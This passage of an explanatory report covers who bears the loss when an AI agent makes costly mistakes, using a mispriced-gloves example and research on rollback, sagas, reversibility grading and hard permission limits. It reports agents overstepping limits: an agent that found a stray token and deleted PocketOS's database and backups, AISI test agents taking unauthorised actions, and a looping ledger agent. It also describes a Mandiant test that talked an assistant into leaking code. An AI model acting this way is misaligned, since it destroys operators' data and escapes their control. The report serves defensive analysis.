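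The distributor would find it harder to show a grossly unfair result for the gloves. A customer who bought two cases cost it $86, and a court would look at that one contract, not the total of $10,320. The distributor would have to rely on showing that each buyer had reason to know the price was a mistake. A price 92% below normal is strong evidence that a regular customer had reason to know, but shops sometimes sell at a loss to attract new customers.

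| Buyer | What the buyer probably knew | Distributor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller who read about a "pricing error" on a bargain-hunting forum and ordered 150 cases | That the price was wrong | Strong |
| Hospital that pays $60 every month and ordered 10 cases | Enough to suspect an error | Fairly strong |
| Dental practice that had never bought gloves here and ordered 2 cases | Perhaps nothing | Weak |
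| Hospital whose purchasing agent ordered 40 cases without a person's review | Unclear, because nobody at the hospital saw the price | Uncertain |

The reseller's order accounts for $6,450 of the loss, so the distributor might cancel it and honour the small orders from new customers. Cancelling an order also has practical costs, which can exceed the $43 saved per case.

Whether a seller can cancel a mispriced sale can also depend on how the error arose. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online seller withdraw from the sale of a laptop at €245 because faulty software had changed the price from the €2,650 the seller had entered. But German law generally gives no such right for a hidden error in the calculation behind a price. The distributor's agent calculated its price from a cost in the wrong unit and published that price unchanged. This looks more like a calculation error,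 so a German court might hold the distributor to a sale that an American court would cancel.

Terms of sale can improve the seller's position. A clause that allows cancellation for an obvious pricing error will usually hold against a business customer, and a negotiated supply contract may fix the hospital's price at $60 whatever the web shop shows. Such clauses are less secure against consumers, because EU and UK rules on unfair terms can invalidate a clause that lets the seller cancel at will while the customer stays committed. A shop that regularly advertises low prices and then cancels the orders may also break the rules on misleading advertising, even if each cancellation is valid. An agent that makes the same pricing error every few weeks could cause such a breach without anyone at the company intending it.

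### What officials said about responsibility in 2025 and 2026

A California law, AB 316, rules out arguments like Air Canada's. In force since January 2026, it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a damage claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, for example that they took reasonable care or that someone else was also at fault.

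Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, a Reuters report. He argued that when companies had said agents broke loose, audit trails later showed that the agents had followed instructions. He added that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct", according to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026).

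Ferguson was answering a question about agents that had broken into computer systems, not about sales. His hammer comparison also doesn't settle who counts as the user. In those incidents the developers were testing their own agents, so they were both makers and users. At the glove distributor the maker and the user are different companies, and his reasoning suggests that the distributor is responsible for the deal, because it chose to let software set its prices. That would fit the position he took in 2024, when, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, he opposed penalising the maker of an AI writing tool for the fake reviews its customers could produce with it.

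The comparison also works best when the agent does what someone asked. The agent followed the distributor's instruction to add 25% to the supplier's cost, but nobody told it to sell gloves below cost. A court would probably still hold the distributor responsible, but for putting the agent in charge of prices rather than for telling it to make that sale.

Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's remarks that companies will in effect need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. That is sensible advice, but a speech cannot impose such a requirement. Ferguson announced no rule and said it was not the time for new laws. A more concrete development came a few days later, when the FTC was reported to have opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, covering agents' safety controls and the handling of consumer data.

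### Does a shop have to consent to an agent?

The most important court case about shopping agents so far concerns who may use them on a retailer's site. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and in November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

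The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant was a tool, not a person, and that it was the user who accessed Amazon with its help. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer but never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges were also wary of Amazon's reading of the Act because it could have made ordinary shoppers liable for helping to commit a crime.

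The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, given the facts before it at that stage. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including for negligence, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the one gaining access. They did not consider who is bound when an agent makes a purchase.

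Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, but the appeals court let the ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December the district judge dismissed part of the complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). So the appeals court has made hacking law a weak basis for excluding an agent that works through its user's own browser, but the wider dispute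 is unresolved.

A shop can still set rules for its customers, as the Ninth Circuit noted. In September, for example, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that these conditions are an agreement with the shopper, and that Meta is not a party to it. A shop that wants to enforce them in court may therefore have to sue its own customers.

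The glove distributor might also be unable to tell which buyers are agents. Muse uses an ordinary browser, and Meta has said that Muse's visits appear as the user's own activity. A ban on agents in the distributor's terms would not stop such an agent from ordering at $5. Once its system had accepted the order, the distributor would have to argue about both the ban and the mistake.

### Dividing the loss by contract

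The law determines who owes what to the customer. The distributor can then try to recover some of its loss from the agent's vendor, and the outcome usually depends on their contract. Software vendors commonly exclude liability for lost profits and cap other liability at the fees paid over the past year. If the distributor pays $500 a month, the cap would be $6,000, well short of $10,320, and the vendor would first argue that its product had worked correctly on bad data.

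National Law Review advises buyers to define in the contract what the agent may do, require access controls and approval gates, and secure rights to audit the system and to be told promptly of incidents. It also advises them to control changes to the model or its features, since the agent may behave differently if the vendor replaces the model overnight. The article objects to vendors that advertise their agents as ready for business while disclaiming responsibility for unauthorised actions. A large customer may be able to negotiate these protections, but a small distributor will probably have to accept the standard terms and limit its exposure in other ways.

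Payment rules also divide the loss, and they can make the seller pay for another party's error. Suppose a consumer asks a shopping agent for 2 cases of gloves and it buys 20, for $1,200. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, US law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards. The bank that issued the card covers the rest at first, but it may pass the loss on to the seller unless the seller can show that the payment was properly authorised, for example with a signed mandate. It is unsettled whether a payment is "unauthorised" when the consumer gave the agent the card and the agent misunderstood the request.

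In the glove example, the distributor's best claim may be against the supplier rather than the customer or the software vendor. The supplier changed its data feed from cases to boxes, and the distributor relied on the feed much as Moffatt relied on the chatbot. But the new figure was correct for a box, and if the supplier had labelled the unit anywhere in the feed, it could reply that the distributor's software should have read the label. The distributor's claim would be much easier to win if the contract required the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the format.

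## What can be undone at each stage of an order

Cancelling a sale doesn't put the gloves back on the shelf, even if the law lets the distributor cancel every $5 sale. How much a company can reverse depends on how far the order has gone and on what "reverse" means. *Restoring* a state means putting everything back exactly as it was. A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a return. A refund returns the customer's money, but the ledger then shows two payments, and the payment processor has usually kept its fee.

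### Rollback inside one database

Databases have been able to restore data exactly for decades. A program opens a database transaction, makes its changes, and then either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back, which discards them all. Suppose the order system records a sale of 10 cases and lowers the stock count by 10 in one such transaction. If the stock change fails, the database discards the sale as well. Other programs normally can't see either change before the commit, so nobody will have acted on the discarded sale.

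After the commit, rollback is no longer available. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports a test of a public tool that lets agents write to a database. The tool committed each change before it returned a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to discard.

A company can still restore committed data from a saved copy, but this can destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy. Both edits disappeared in all four versions of the test. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. Each time, the data matched its starting state, so a check that only compared before and after would not have detected the loss.

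More selective methods did better. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the other paragraph, and when both edits touched the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. For the gloves, the equivalent is to set the price to $60 only if it is still $5. Reloading last night's price list would also correct the gloves' price, but it would erase every legitimate price change since then.

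### Sagas and compensating actions

A glove order can take days, and a database transaction left open that long delays other programs that need the records it has locked. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of short transactions that each commit separately. If the saga can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that did. The drawback is that other programs can see and use the result of each step before the saga is complete.

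The distributor might pair "reserve stock" with "release stock", "order from supplier" with "cancel supplier order", and "book carrier" with "cancel booking". If the customer's payment then fails, the software cancels the carrier booking, cancels the supplier order, and then releases the stock. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it released the stock first, another customer could buy cases that a lorry was still coming to collect.

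An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't write the recovery plan in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary software to log every tool call. When a call fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the matching compensations in reverse order. On complex problems, systems in which a language model plans the recovery needed 1.5 to 8 times as much time and text from the model.

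RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects when it can't find a compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. It is dangerous for a trading company because tools with permanent effects have no compensation.

A lost confirmation makes even a well-designed saga unreliable. Suppose the agent charges a hospital $600 and the connection drops before the payment processor replies. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the possible errors. If the software charges again, the hospital may pay twice. If it assumes the charge succeeded, the distributor may ship gloves that nobody has paid for. If it issues a refund, it may send $600 to a hospital that never paid. The software should first check whether the charge went through, but it can do so only if the processor provides a way to look it up.

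A saga also runs its compensations only when a step fails, and no step fails when gloves are sold at the wrong price of $5. The payment clears, the warehouse finds the gloves and the lorry arrives on time. The compensations would not run until a person or a separate check identified the price as wrong.

### Why rollback stops at the company's edge

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever restores it must be able to do so alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The distributor has a record of the $60 price and can write it back in seconds. But customers have seen the $5 price and ordered at it, so correcting the database does not undo everything the change caused.

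Trofimov and Novikov describe a compensation that succeeds while the consequences of the original action remain. If a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did in the meantime. If the distributor's reordering software has asked for 4,320 extra cases, the supplier may have put on a night shift to make them, and it will have to pay those workers even if it agrees to cancel the order. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) adds that no software protocol can undo a market price to which competitors have already reacted.

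Other companies' systems could make reversal easier than they do now. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that after a mistaken payment, the software running an agent has little more than a compensating action and a reference number that prevents duplicates. It proposes that outside systems accept an identifier for the agent's whole task so that they could revert all of that task's effects, although this wouldn't undo work already done, such as the supplier's night shift.

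The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four standard labels for a tool's behaviour, such as whether it is read-only or destructive. An agent can't learn from these labels how to reverse an action, how to check whether it took effect, or whether it can be put on hold. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the published descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. The "destructive" label is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only, and just 12.9% of the tools collected had a "destructive" label that met this condition. A tool may have a way to undo its actions that its labels don't mention, but a developer has to check each tool individually to find out.

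Researchers have also given rollback little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined exposed any rollback mechanism.

### When the chance to reverse closes

| Stage | What reversal takes | When the chance closes |
|---|---|---|
| Price published | Write the old price back | When a customer orders or a competitor reacts |
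| Order accepted | Cancel and tell the customer, if the law or the terms allow it | When the goods leave, after which the distributor needs a recall or a return |
| Stock reserved | Release the reservation | When the cases leave the warehouse |
| Supplier order placed | Ask the supplier to cancel, perhaps for a fee | When the supplier makes or ships the goods, unless the contract sets an earlier deadline |
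| Carrier booked | Cancel the booking, or recall the lorry | When the customer takes delivery |
| Goods delivered | Arrange a return with the customer | When the customer uses or resells the gloves |
| Payment settled | Send a refund | Before settlement the seller can simply cancel; afterwards a refund needs enough money in the seller's account |

The closing times are typical, but contracts can change them. A stock reservation is the easiest entry to reverse because it is in the distributor's own system. But while the 240 cases were reserved for $5 customers, the web shop may have shown a hospital that none were left, and releasing the cases won't recover that sale.

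The sender still has some control over goods on the road. International road haulage in Europe mostly follows the CMR convention. Article 12, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Rights & Duties*, lets the sender stop or redirect goods in transit. This right ends at the latest when the receiver gets the second copy of the consignment note, the document that records the shipment, and the carrier must then follow the receiver's instructions. According to legalguide.ie, the sender must also cover the carrier's losses from the change, which may include lost profits. The driver must still be able to carry out the instruction when it arrives. Recalling one pallet from the front of a full lorry could therefore cost more than the gloves are worth. Domestic deliveries follow national law and the carrier's own terms.

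A card payment has two steps. *Authorisation* reserves the money on the customer's card and *capture* collects it. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, part of the payment processor's manual, a seller can cancel a payment for free before it completes. A refund afterwards may incur a fee, and Stripe keeps its original processing fee. Refunds come out of the seller's Stripe balance, and if the balance is too small, a card refund stays pending until more money arrives. This could happen to a shop that has to refund hundreds of orders at once.

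### Unwinding the $5 orders

Suppose someone notices the price after six hours, when 150 of the 240 cases are still in the warehouse, 60 are on lorries and 30 have reached customers.

| Where the cases are | Cases | Remedy | Cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the warehouse | 150 | Cancel, refund and send a voucher | $5 | $750 |
| In transit | 60 | Recall, refund and pay the return freight | $15 | $900 |
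| With customers | 30 | Let the customers keep them | $43 | $1,290 |
| Total | 240 | | | $2,940 |

Honouring every sale would cost $10,320, so unwinding saves $7,380 if the distributor has the right to cancel. Each case cancelled in the warehouse saves $38, and each case recalled from a lorry saves $28. If the distributor had to honour half of the warehouse orders, the total cost would rise by 75 × $38 = $2,850, from $2,940 to $5,790.

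Undoing an order also costs $10 more for each case that has moved from the warehouse to a lorry, and another $28 for each that has moved from the lorry to a customer. An early collection of 100 of the 150 warehouse cases would have added $1,000 to the cost, even without any new mistakes.

That makes a saga's reverse order a poor guide in an emergency, because it would begin with the delivered gloves, where there is least to save. The distributor should correct the price first, because 40 more cases sell every hour. It should then stop the warehouse, then call the carriers, and deal with the delivered cases last.

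Some delivered cases may be recoverable too, but only if they are unopened. If a hospital agrees to send back its gloves, the $15 return freight is much less than the $43 loss. The calculation leaves out staff time and the annoyance of customers who planned around a delivery, which both make reversing an order less attractive than it looks in the table.

### Grading actions by how far they can be undone

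An agent's software could check how reversible an action is before allowing it. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for this purpose. The last column applies them to the gloves.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely | Read the stock count |
| R1 | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | Edit an internal file after saving a copy |
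| R2 | A further action compensates at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Book a carrier with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Send out a lorry |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | Email a quote to a customer |

Of 536 tools graded from 20 MCP servers, 62.1% were R0 (they change nothing) and 21.5% were R4 (their effects are irreversible). R4 tools made up 56.7% of the 203 that change anything. These are percentages of available tools, not of calls, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible.

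The grades are less certain than the percentages make them look. AI helped to draft them, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools. Of the 148 that Sufi rated, 75 matched the original label, 67 received a stricter one and 6 a more lenient one. Sufi made 139 of these ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches, so the review was not an independent test. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, and the review left only two in that class. Some of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might observe a change, which depends on how a company uses the tool and can't be determined from the tool's name.

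Waghmare and Sufi also examined what a guard built on these classes would have done in 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on standard agent tests. Prompt injection attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The guard would have stopped all 29 actions to request approval, while a simple rule requiring approval before every write would have stopped 18.

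All 11 extra cases arose because the guard was designed to treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. When the guard treated web visits as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. So the comparison is better evidence about leaks through apparently read-only tools, the weakness behind EchoLeak, than about the value of grading reversibility.

The guard also would have interrupted people no less often than the simple rule. Over 1,209 benign runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, against 1,895 for the simple rule. Only 119 of the 770 benign runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Because this was a replay, nobody approved or refused anything, and the effect on real losses is unknown.

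The classes also don't distinguish between small and large changes. R4 covers any content that a company deliberately delivers to outsiders, so a strict reading would probably forbid an agent to publish any price on its own, whether it cut the price by 1% or by 92%. Alibaba's agent makes small price changes every day. Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to be used alongside a measure of severity, and a shop that used only the classes would either stop its repricing or ignore the labels.

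Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software look for a way back before it permits an action. People who know the field first record which tools reverse which others, and how completely. POLAR searches these records for a sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation loses points for whatever it can't recover, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

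score = min(step 1, step 2, …, step *n*)

POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. An order with two undo steps at 0.99 and 0.855 would pass, but adding a third step at 0 would reduce the score to 0.

In tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, POLAR improved average task scores in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, five of the six agents did worse, and the strongest agent's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

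In the shop results, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are the compensating actions a shop uses to put things right. A refund is itself hard to take back, so a gate that blocks any action it can't undo may also block the actions needed to correct a mistake.

Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for a way to undo an action. A stripped-down version of POLAR that refused almost every change improved one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether POLAR made the agents safer.

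A third proposal grades the whole job. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define the *reversibility ratio* as

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact undo) / all available tools

If the glove agent has six tools for reading data, one for reserving stock, and one each for prices, supplier orders and carriers, ρ is 7/10. Zhai and colleagues argue that a mistaken action with no exact undo causes a loss that no planning can remove, and that a mistaken irreversible action makes full correction impossible. Both claims follow directly from their definitions, but they help explain why a better model wouldn't solve the problem. It may make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't reverse an action such as sending an email.

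The ratio is a crude measure of risk. Giving the agent ten more reading tools would raise ρ to 17/20 without removing any way for it to lose money. The ratio also gives equal weight to a tool the agent uses once a year and one it uses every minute.

Zhai and colleagues' experiments give more practical guidance on how far back to go when a user changes a request midway. In simulated tasks, one agent undid its work only back to the earliest action that conflicted with the change. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 of an agent that undid everything and started again, and it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for the other agent. The distributor can likewise leave alone every order that came in before the price changed.

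### Holding an order before it becomes final

Reversal becomes more expensive at each stage, so a company can choose to wait before moving an order to the next one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools. The software carries out reversible actions at once but holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole task has succeeded. In 500 trials where the task failed and no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a saga that could only compensate afterwards sent 400. Both delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of successful tasks.

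Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, 300 of the 500 unwanted ones were sent. A hold prevents a loss only if something reveals the mistake before the hold ends. Atomix doesn't check whether a price makes sense, so a $5 order that ran without errors would go through unless the distributor added its own check.

Payment systems already let merchants place a hold on a customer's money before taking it. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives the example of hotels that authorise the full amount before a guest arrives and capture it at checkout. Stripe says an authorisation for an online card payment usually lasts seven days. Cancelling within that time releases the customer's money without a refund, and Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* suggests checking suspicious orders before capture.

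The *Authorize and Capture Guide* for WooCommerce, a web-shop program, warns that orders from AI agents need a separate setting in Stripe's control panel. Without it, the system captures their payments automatically, even if the shop has chosen to capture payments later. Holding a payment also doesn't stop the goods from being shipped, so the warehouse needs a separate hold.

If the distributor had kept every order in the warehouse for slightly more than six hours, all 240 cases would still have been there when someone noticed the price. Cancelling them would have cost 240 × $5 = $1,200 instead of $2,940, a saving of $1,740.

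The hold would also delay every correct order. If 1% of customers went elsewhere for faster delivery, the distributor would lose 9.6 sales a day, or about $115 in profit at $12 each. At that rate, the hold would pay for itself only if a mistake of this size happened at least once every 15 days. This calculation also leaves out the harm to customers who stay and wait, which may be far more than $12 for a hospital that runs out of gloves for an afternoon.

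To delay far fewer orders, the distributor could hold only those for products whose price has fallen by more than 20% since the previous day. This would have caught all 240 cases while delaying almost nothing on a normal day, although it would be a nuisance during a planned sale. During the hold, the shop's automatic reply should read "order received", so that the shop doesn't accept the order too soon.

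Delaying some actions defeats their purpose. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent can't learn how a counterparty will respond to an offer without making it. So when a purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers, some of its moves will reach them before anyone knows whether the deal is good.

Bhatia and Neuman also warn that if undoing mistakes becomes cheap and automatic, developers may let agents guess more often, because they save time by skipping checks while others pay for the reversals. Nobody has measured this effect in agents, and researchers still dispute the similar claim that safer cars encourage riskier driving. Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every reversal against the agent that caused it, even if the reversal went smoothly. At the distributor, that would mean recording the 150 warehouse cases as 150 mispriced sales, even though each one cost only a $5 voucher.

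## Permissions: limiting what an agent can commit

Permissions limit the damage from an agent's mistakes in advance by determining what the agent can do, whereas reversing an order limits the damage afterwards. The glove distributor had given its agent permission to set prices, which was all the agent needed to publish the $5 price.

### Why write access needs more than a list of users

Rules about reading data mostly concern who may see what. A clerk, but not a competitor, may see the price each hospital pays, and it matters little whether the clerk looks once or fifty times. A company can therefore write most of its rules for a retrieval assistant as a list of users and the records open to them. Many companies get even that list wrong. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a March report by Google's security consultancy, found that language models expose old mistakes in access settings,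 because employees can now easily find files they were never supposed to open.

Write access differs from read access because each use adds to what the company owes or has to deliver. Permission to order gloves covers an order for 20,000 cases as well as one for 20, so write access also needs limits on amount, rate, counterparty and time. The distributor might let its agent spend up to $50,000 per order and $350,000 a week on gloves, with three named suppliers, until the end of the month.

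The security principle of *least privilege* is to give each program only the access its task requires. A *hard limit* is a bound that software outside the model enforces, so the model's output cannot override it, even after a successful prompt injection.

### PocketOS and the token that could delete everything

A login can give an agent far more authority than anyone intended. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for rental businesses. The Indian Express's *‘No warning, no confirmation’* relays the account that its founder, Jer Crane, posted on X.

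The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it hit a credential mismatch. It found an API token (a string of characters that software accepts in place of a password) elsewhere in the system and used it to send a deletion command. The token had no restrictions, and the command required no confirmation. It deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, and rental businesses could no longer see their recent reservations. PocketOS restored a partial backup, so at least one copy must have survived, but large gaps remained at the time of the article.

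When someone asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. A model can produce a plausible explanation after any failure, so its answer is weak evidence of why it acted. The answer does suggest that the agent had been given rules and that they didn't stop it. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane wrote, and argued that real safeguards belong in the infrastructure.

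Crane mostly blames that infrastructure, but by his own account PocketOS had also left a powerful token where a coding agent could find it. The company would probably have kept its data if the token had allowed only the job it was made for, or if the backups had needed a different login. A second Mandiant report, also called *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026), recommends keeping raw keys and long-lived tokens out of reach of the tools on a developer's machine. Mandiant gives this advice after a different incident, in which an attacker took over a programmer's AI session, but it applies equally well to an agent that looks for a way round an obstacle.

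Other agents have also looked for ways around their limits. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this isn't a failure rate for commercial products. Still, a limit on one tool protects little if the agent can reach another login without that limit.

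The glove distributor could give its agent one login that reads the supplier's feed and a second that can change only the price field. Its software could issue the second as a token that expires after 15 minutes, by which time the agent has finished that run's prices. An agent that later found the token in a file could not use it. But neither precaution would have prevented the $5 price, because the agent set it using the correct login while that login was valid.

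Companies have to know what access their agents have before they can limit it. Only 21% of executives reported complete visibility of their agents' permissions, tool use or data access, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026). The figure comes from a briefing by a consortium that has a reason to stress the problem, because it promotes its own security standard for agents.

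### The ledger agent that could not stop

Mandiant's September report also describes an accounting agent that got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (paid requests to other software) in less than an hour. The case involved no attacker and no stolen or stray token. The loop cost about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

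Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail, which he also attributes to Mandiant. The agent was reconciling ledger anomalies for a global financial-services company and could read and write the billing databases directly. It came across a corrupted null value (a damaged entry where the software expected data), and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person, and every attempt involved more paid calls.

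The figures imply about $3.33 per call and at least 250 calls a minute. If an alert had reached someone after ten minutes and that person had needed ten more to stop the agent, the bill would already have been about $16,700. Churchill argues for a ceiling that the software checks before each paid call. With a ceiling of 200 calls, the agent would have stopped in under a minute and spent about $670. Although Churchill runs agents for a living and describes his own company's practice in the same article, the arithmetic supports his argument.

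The two harms need different controls. The agent was able to disrupt transactions because it had write access to the billing databases, and Churchill suggests that an agent for this job should only propose corrections. The bill came from the number of paid calls, and a read-only assistant stuck in the same loop could have run up an equally large bill.

An ordinary model account needs a cap for the same reason. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the AI evaluator METR disclosed the theft of one of its API keys, which the intruder used to spend $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no natural ceiling on its spending, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on a key. A short-lived key might not have been enough, because the intruder had set up lasting access to the server and could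 perhaps have collected each new key. A budget for the whole account would have limited the theft whichever key the intruder used. The security company Forcepoint recommends budgets for individual keys, users and teams, and automatic circuit breakers, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*.

The ledger case also helps to explain when prompt instructions are useful. An instruction such as "stop if you are stuck" can cover thousands of situations that no programmer listed, but it works only if the model recognises the situation and obeys. The models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested often attempted forbidden calls despite an instruction to verify authorisation first. A cap on calls takes effect whether or not the model understands null values or thinks it is making progress, but it limits only what its author chose to count. It would not have saved PocketOS, where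 a single command may have been enough to do the damage.

### Testing the limits on the $5 price

The distributor could have put several hard limits between its agent and the web shop. Some would have worked much better than others.

| Rule | What the rule checks against | Result | Loss over six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sell below cost | Supplier's feed: $4 | $5 passes | $10,320 |
| Never sell below the last invoice | Paid invoice: $48 | $5 blocked | None |
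| Never change a price by more than 15% | Current price: $60 | $5 blocked | None |
| Stop sales after 20 cases at a new price | Order system's own count | Sales stop after half an hour | $860 |

The first rule fails here, although it sounds the safest, because it relies on the same misread cost of $4. The other three work because each uses information that did not come from the faulty feed. A limit has to use data independent of the agent's input, or the same error will affect both the agent's decision and the check on it.

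A check can also lose its independence. An invoice is no longer a good check if the supplier starts to invoice by the box as well, and neither is the current price once a wrong price gets through. If $5 is already in the database, the correct price of $60 is a rise of 1,100%, and the 15% limit will block the correction. It is safer to measure each change against the last price a person approved.

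That also closes another gap. When given a price outside its limit, some pricing software moves as far towards it as the limit allows, rather than rejecting it. The agent's first run would then set the gloves at $51. The second run, measured against $51, would set them at $43.35, already below the real cost, and the sixteenth would reach $5. An agent that reprices every hour would get there in less than a day without breaking the 15% rule.

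The stop after 20 cases should apply only after a price change. The shop normally sells 40 cases an hour, so a constant limit of 20 would interrupt ordinary trade every half hour. The count has to start when the price changes and end when someone has looked at the new price. The software must also count an order before accepting it. If it counts afterwards, a reseller's first order for 150 cases goes through in full and costs $6,450.

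If the supplier changed the units for 300 products and each lost the same $860 before its own stop took effect, the total loss would be $258,000. The distributor therefore also needs a limit across its whole catalogue. For instance, the software could suspend all repricing when more than ten products reach the 15% limit on the same day, since a fault in the feed is then more likely than that many separate bargains.

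### Suppliers, duplicate orders and payment

On the buying side, a list of approved suppliers stops an agent from sending money to an unknown company. The list has to be specific. In a Mandiant test reported by Help Net Security, testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it a token for an account they controlled on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant was able to copy confidential code into the testers' account.

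A distributor that approves an online marketplace also approves every seller on it. It should instead keep a list of individually approved sellers and their bank details, which the agent has no permission to edit. An approved supplier can still overcharge.

An agent can place duplicate orders in two ways. The first is that the connection fails after the agent has sent an order, and its software sends the order again. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique reference attached to both attempts. When the supplier's system receives the same reference twice, it returns the first result instead of creating a second order. The second is that the agent forgets its first order and creates a new one. The key doesn't help here, because the new order gets a new reference. Mona's repeated orders for the Stockholm café apparently arose this way. To catch such orders, the purchasing software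 has to compare each one with the stock already on its way.

Caps on single orders have a related weakness. An agent told to buy 60 cases with a cap of 20 per order can satisfy both rules by placing three orders, without intending to evade the cap. A weekly limit on each product is harder to bypass by accident.

Companies have long separated ordering from paying so that one dishonest employee cannot invent a supplier and pay it. The distributor can do the same with an agent by letting the agent's login place orders and having a separate program release the money only when the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. Ordinary code can make this comparison, and is probably better suited to it than a second agent, since the second agent in Project Vend shared many of the first one's blind spots.

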